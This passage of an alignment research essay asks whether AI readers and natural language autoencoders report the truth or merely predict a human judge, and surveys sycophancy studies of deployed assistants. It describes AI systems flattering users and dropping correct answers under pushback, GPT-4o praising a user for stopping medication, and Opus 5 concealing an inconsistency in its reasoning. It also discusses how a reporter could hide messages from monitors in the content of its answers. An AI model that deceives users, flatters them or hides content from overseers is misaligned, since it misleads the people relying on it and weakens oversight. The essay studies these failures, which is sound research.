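None of these studies trained an oracle on labels from someone with false beliefs about the target model. Li and colleagues' reader is good evidence that readers can ignore what the target model has learned, and Bersia and Gaintseva's shows that training can make a reader stop reporting something. Neither tested whether human labels make a reader predict the labeler.

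### Whether rebuilding the activation forces translation

Natural language autoencoders resemble the 2022 contest proposals that rewarded a reporter for being useful to another AI. The reconstructor depends entirely on the verbalizer's description, much as the video predictor in Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's proposal depended on the reporter. If the description omits a theft that the activation encodes, the rebuilt activation will be slightly wrong and the verbalizer's reward will be lower. A reporter that gives only the judge's conclusions should therefore score worse than one that also describes the theft.

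The difference may be very small, however. Take the earlier example of 100 questions, in which activations lie at +3 or −3 depending on what people believe and at +1 or −1 depending on what is true. People are right about 90 of the questions, and suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally common for both. The total variance is 9 + 1 = 10. If a description gives only what people believe, the reconstructor can recover the first number exactly, and its best guess for the second is 0.8 in the same direction. Its average squared error is

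0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.36

The description therefore explains 96.4% of the variance, but anyone who took it as the truth would be wrong about all ten disputed questions. Adding the truth would raise the figure to 100%, so training favors adding it by only 3.6 percentage points. Real autoencoders leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained and must keep each description under 500 tokens, so they could easily omit something that matters a great deal to the owner but barely affects the activation.

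A description can also identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better than the descriptions at classifying what the same activations contained. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) investigates whether richer feedback could reward information that matching a single activation misses.

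The Alignment Research Center's main objection to the contest proposals was that a reporter might hide messages in its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Activations reconstructed from the altered descriptions were only slightly less accurate, so the verbalizer was probably not hiding much in its choice of words. The researchers still expect that enough training would produce a hidden code.

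Those tests would not detect the Center's harder version, in which the content of the answers carries the message, because a paraphrase or translation keeps the content. Something like a mild form of this may already be happening. When the researchers deleted false claims from descriptions, reconstruction worsened more if the claim was related to the text than if it was unrelated. A description that names the wrong Korean king still indicates that the text is about a Korean dynasty. A false statement about the diamond could similarly help rebuild the predictor's activations, and the loss has no term that penalizes false statements.

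The method's first stage is the part most like training on a judge's labels. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries from the text, without access to the activations, and was told to imagine what a language model would be thinking at that point. A verbalizer that copies these summaries learns to predict what an outside observer would conclude. The later training rewards it for going beyond this, and the improvement in reconstruction suggests that it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. To test whether the verbalizer still repeats Opus 4.5's mistakes, researchers would need activations that Opus 4.5 reliably misjudges from the text.

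## Observations of deployed assistants answering to the listener

Developers train most chatbots partly on human ratings, so the behavior of deployed chatbots is evidence of how rewarding human approval affects a language model. The best-known such behavior is sycophancy, or fitting an answer to what the listener seems to believe or want. For example, someone who says that knuckle cracking gave them arthritis may get a different answer from someone who asks about it without stating a view.

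A chatbot can be sycophantic without saying anything false, for example by flattering a bad poem or taking the user's side in a political argument. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates opinion sycophancy, in which a model gives up a neutral position to endorse the user's view, from factual sycophancy, in which it corrects a false claim and later accepts it. Only factual sycophancy could be an instance of the worst case, and only if the model knows the claim is false. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) includes this condition in its strict definition of sycophancy.

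### Three people a model could be predicting

A model could give a sycophantic answer by predicting the typical writer of such a text, the current user, or the raters who scored answers during training. Suppose most people who write about knuckle cracking blame it for arthritis, the raters were doctors who considered it harmless, and one user is convinced it causes gout. A model that imitates typical writers will answer this user that cracking causes arthritis, one that simulates the raters will answer that it is harmless, and one that predicts the user's beliefs will answer that it causes gout.

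It is less clear why deployed assistants agree with their users. The user's stated view is part of the text, and a model may have learned from written conversations that people often go along with each other. Raters may also prefer replies that agree with the view in the prompt, and a model that predicts what raters prefer would then learn to agree with users. Users are themselves the raters when developers train on thumbs-up feedback.

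### From stated opinions to apparent education

Perez and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, asked models about disputed topics such as politics and philosophy after the user had stated a view. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez's team found that large models already agreed with the user after pre-training alone, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither added to this nor removed it. Wei and colleagues (2023) found the same tendency in large base models from Google, and found that training to follow instructions increased it. But the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

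Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some tests used questions with right answers, and the user either suggested a wrong answer when asking or objected after the assistant had answered correctly. In this study and two others, chat models dropped a correct answer on 10% to 80% of questions after an objection, depending on the model and the wording. Sharma and colleagues also examined the ratings that Anthropic used in training. Both the human raters and the reward models trained on their ratings sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a truthful one, so the raters' bias had reached the training signal.

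Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models questions from TruthfulQA and a science test, along with descriptions of users who differed in education, English proficiency and country of origin. The models gave less accurate answers, and refused more often, when the user was described as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States. The models were not necessarily simulating these users, because a refusal expresses no belief, and a wrong answer given to a less educated person might not be the one that person would have given.

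In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Whether users claimed to be beginner, intermediate or advanced changed each model's rate by no more than 4.4%. Models that treated the opinion as evidence should have given an advanced user's view more weight.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one widely shared reply, the model congratulated someone for stopping psychiatric medication.

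OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It also said that the chatbot's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

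A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the older signals give a truthful reply 1 point more than an agreeable false one, and users approve of 80% of agreeable replies but only 50% of truthful ones. If approval is worth w points, the truthful reply scores 1 + 0.5w on average and the agreeable one scores 0.8w, so training favors agreement only when w is above about 3.3. If other changes cut the older signals' advantage to 0.2 points, the threshold drops to about 0.7. An approval weight that had been harmless could then make the model sycophantic.

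OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before release, but none of those that decided whether to release a model measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but this trial was especially unlikely to catch sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

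OpenAI said in an earlier, shorter note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the effects of the other changes. The episode is good evidence that rewarding approval is risky, but only weak evidence of how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

### How newer assistants score

OpenAI then trained GPT-5 against sycophancy directly by scoring its replies for it and using the score as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better:

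| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

In an early trial with real users, the fast version of GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. The improvement is probably real, but if similar graders scored both the training and the test, part of it may come from GPT-5 learning what those graders count as sycophantic.

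In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had improved markedly in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a test for sycophancy in which other AI models probe the new model in about 3,200 sessions and a judge model scores the transcripts on several dozen traits. Opus 5 misled users about as often as three other recent Claude models or less often. It did worse than one of them, Mythos 5, on condescension and on being a "wet blanket," so reducing flattery may make a model worse in other ways.

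We can learn little about the human simulator from these scores. Anthropic defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so a model could improve its score just by giving fewer compliments. Anthropic also says the scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms and are useful mainly for comparing models. Mythos 5 was both the judge and one of the models compared. Neither company's scores show whether a model knew that the claim it agreed with was false.

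### Politeness, reward or uncertainty

Sycophancy has several plausible explanations. The model may have learned from text to agree with whoever is speaking, or its raters may have rewarded agreement. It may also be unsure of the answer and treat the user's opinion as evidence, which is often reasonable. Yao and colleagues compared these explanations by testing 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from base model to release, on four multiple-choice tests.

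They first measured how firmly a model held an answer, then how far a suggestion moved it:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the suggestion's push is at least as large as the original answer's lead. Suppose a base model gives the right answer 50% probability and a wrong one 20%, a lead of 0.92 in log-odds. Its assistant version gives them 95% and 1%, a lead of 4.55. After a suggestion with a push of 2 toward the wrong answer, the base model prefers that answer by about three to one, while the assistant still prefers the right one by about 13 to one. Counting changed answers would make the assistant look much less sycophantic, although the suggestion moved both models equally.

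Post-training made models much firmer, multiplying the top answer's lead over the second-best by about two to twenty. But it mostly preserved which sources the models gave more weight. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten comparisons of this kind, repeated over model families and tests, base models favored the same source as their released versions in 196 of 200 cases. Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore seems to begin in pre-training.

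Politeness can't explain all of this deference, because a sentence that merely mentioned an option, such as "One of the listed options is B," had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. Part of the effect may come from repeating a letter, much as a repeated word may have misled the probes in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment.

When the user objected to an answer by writing, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models dropped more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user proposed a specific wrong answer, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had originally got right. Several gave up their firmest answers nearly as often as their least firm ones, which is hard to explain as a sensible response to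 evidence. Qwen2.5 was an exception, switching on only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

Reward for agreement explains this better than uncertainty does, but it doesn't fully explain why Tülu 3 models backed down most after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced the habit in those models, while in OLMo 2 models it grew at every stage. Fine-tuning may teach models to back down, since its example conversations contain many assistants who apologize after an objection, usually because they were wrong. A model that learned from those conversations to back down would be imitating a writer, the helpful Assistant, rather than predicting a judge.

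Yao and colleagues tested mostly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and looked only at the letter each model chose, so their results may not hold for models that reason before answering. They also cite a conflicting result from *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), in which smaller base models gave up about half their answers when challenged.

### Whether the model held the right answer

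A model that answers correctly and then backs down must have had the right answer available. It is harder to tell what a model has worked out when the user's opinion comes first. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in three open assistants, using science questions that each model answered correctly when no opinion was given but got wrong after the user stated a wrong one.

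The researchers copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see where this restored the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion began to influence the answer around layer 12, but the model did not retrieve an answer until layer 17. A few attention heads, components that move information between tokens, carried the opinion. When they disabled these heads, most of the sycophancy disappeared and accuracy on ordinary questions barely fell. In the other two models, more heads carried the opinion.

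The model could therefore find the right answer once the researchers blocked the opinion. But while it was agreeing with the user, the heads that normally retrieve the right answer strongly encoded the user's wrong one. The opinion had apparently redirected the retrieval. The right answer may have been present elsewhere in the network, but the model may never have worked it out in those cases. The quirky models' middle layers, by contrast, usually contained the truth even when the models answered as Bob. When the user only asked whether the model was sure, other heads suppressed its original answer and promoted a new one, which looks more like overriding knowledge the model already had.

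*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examines models that reason in writing before they answer. A model's activations at the end of each sentence predicted how strongly it favored the right answer over the user's wrong one. This shows which answer the model favors, but not whether a model that favors the wrong answer still represents which one is right.

The clearest mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answer come from cases where nobody had stated an opinion. In one Anthropic example, Opus 5 calculated 3,300 for a multiple-choice accounting question, but that wasn't among the options. It chose about 3,600 and, according to its private reasoning, left out a figure that would have exposed the inconsistency. In another session, natural language autoencoder descriptions suggested that Opus 5 was considering how a grader would interpret its actions, although it was not in training. These descriptions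 are often wrong about details, but both cases look more like predicting a judge's response than pleasing a listener. The accounting answer may also have been a sincere guess at what the question's author intended, although the working shown for it was dishonest.

### An owner who states no opinion

In most of these tests, the assistant could read the user's opinion in the prompt. Burns and colleagues' students could likewise read the judge's opinion when the researchers wrote it into the question. The SmartVault's owner, however, asks about the diamond without saying where they think it is. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara's descriptions of users are closer to the SmartVault case because they contained no answer to copy, but the study did not establish that the models were predicting those users' beliefs.

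The training signals also differ. If users gave more thumbs-ups to agreeable replies, a truthful GPT-4o would have received less reward, whereas training does not penalize a truthful reporter in the worst case.

Outsiders can also check a chatbot's claims about knuckles or medication. OpenAI learned about GPT-4o's behavior within days, partly because people who saw the replies could tell something was wrong. People watching the vault's footage would have no reason to complain about a human simulator, because its answers would match what they already believed from the footage.
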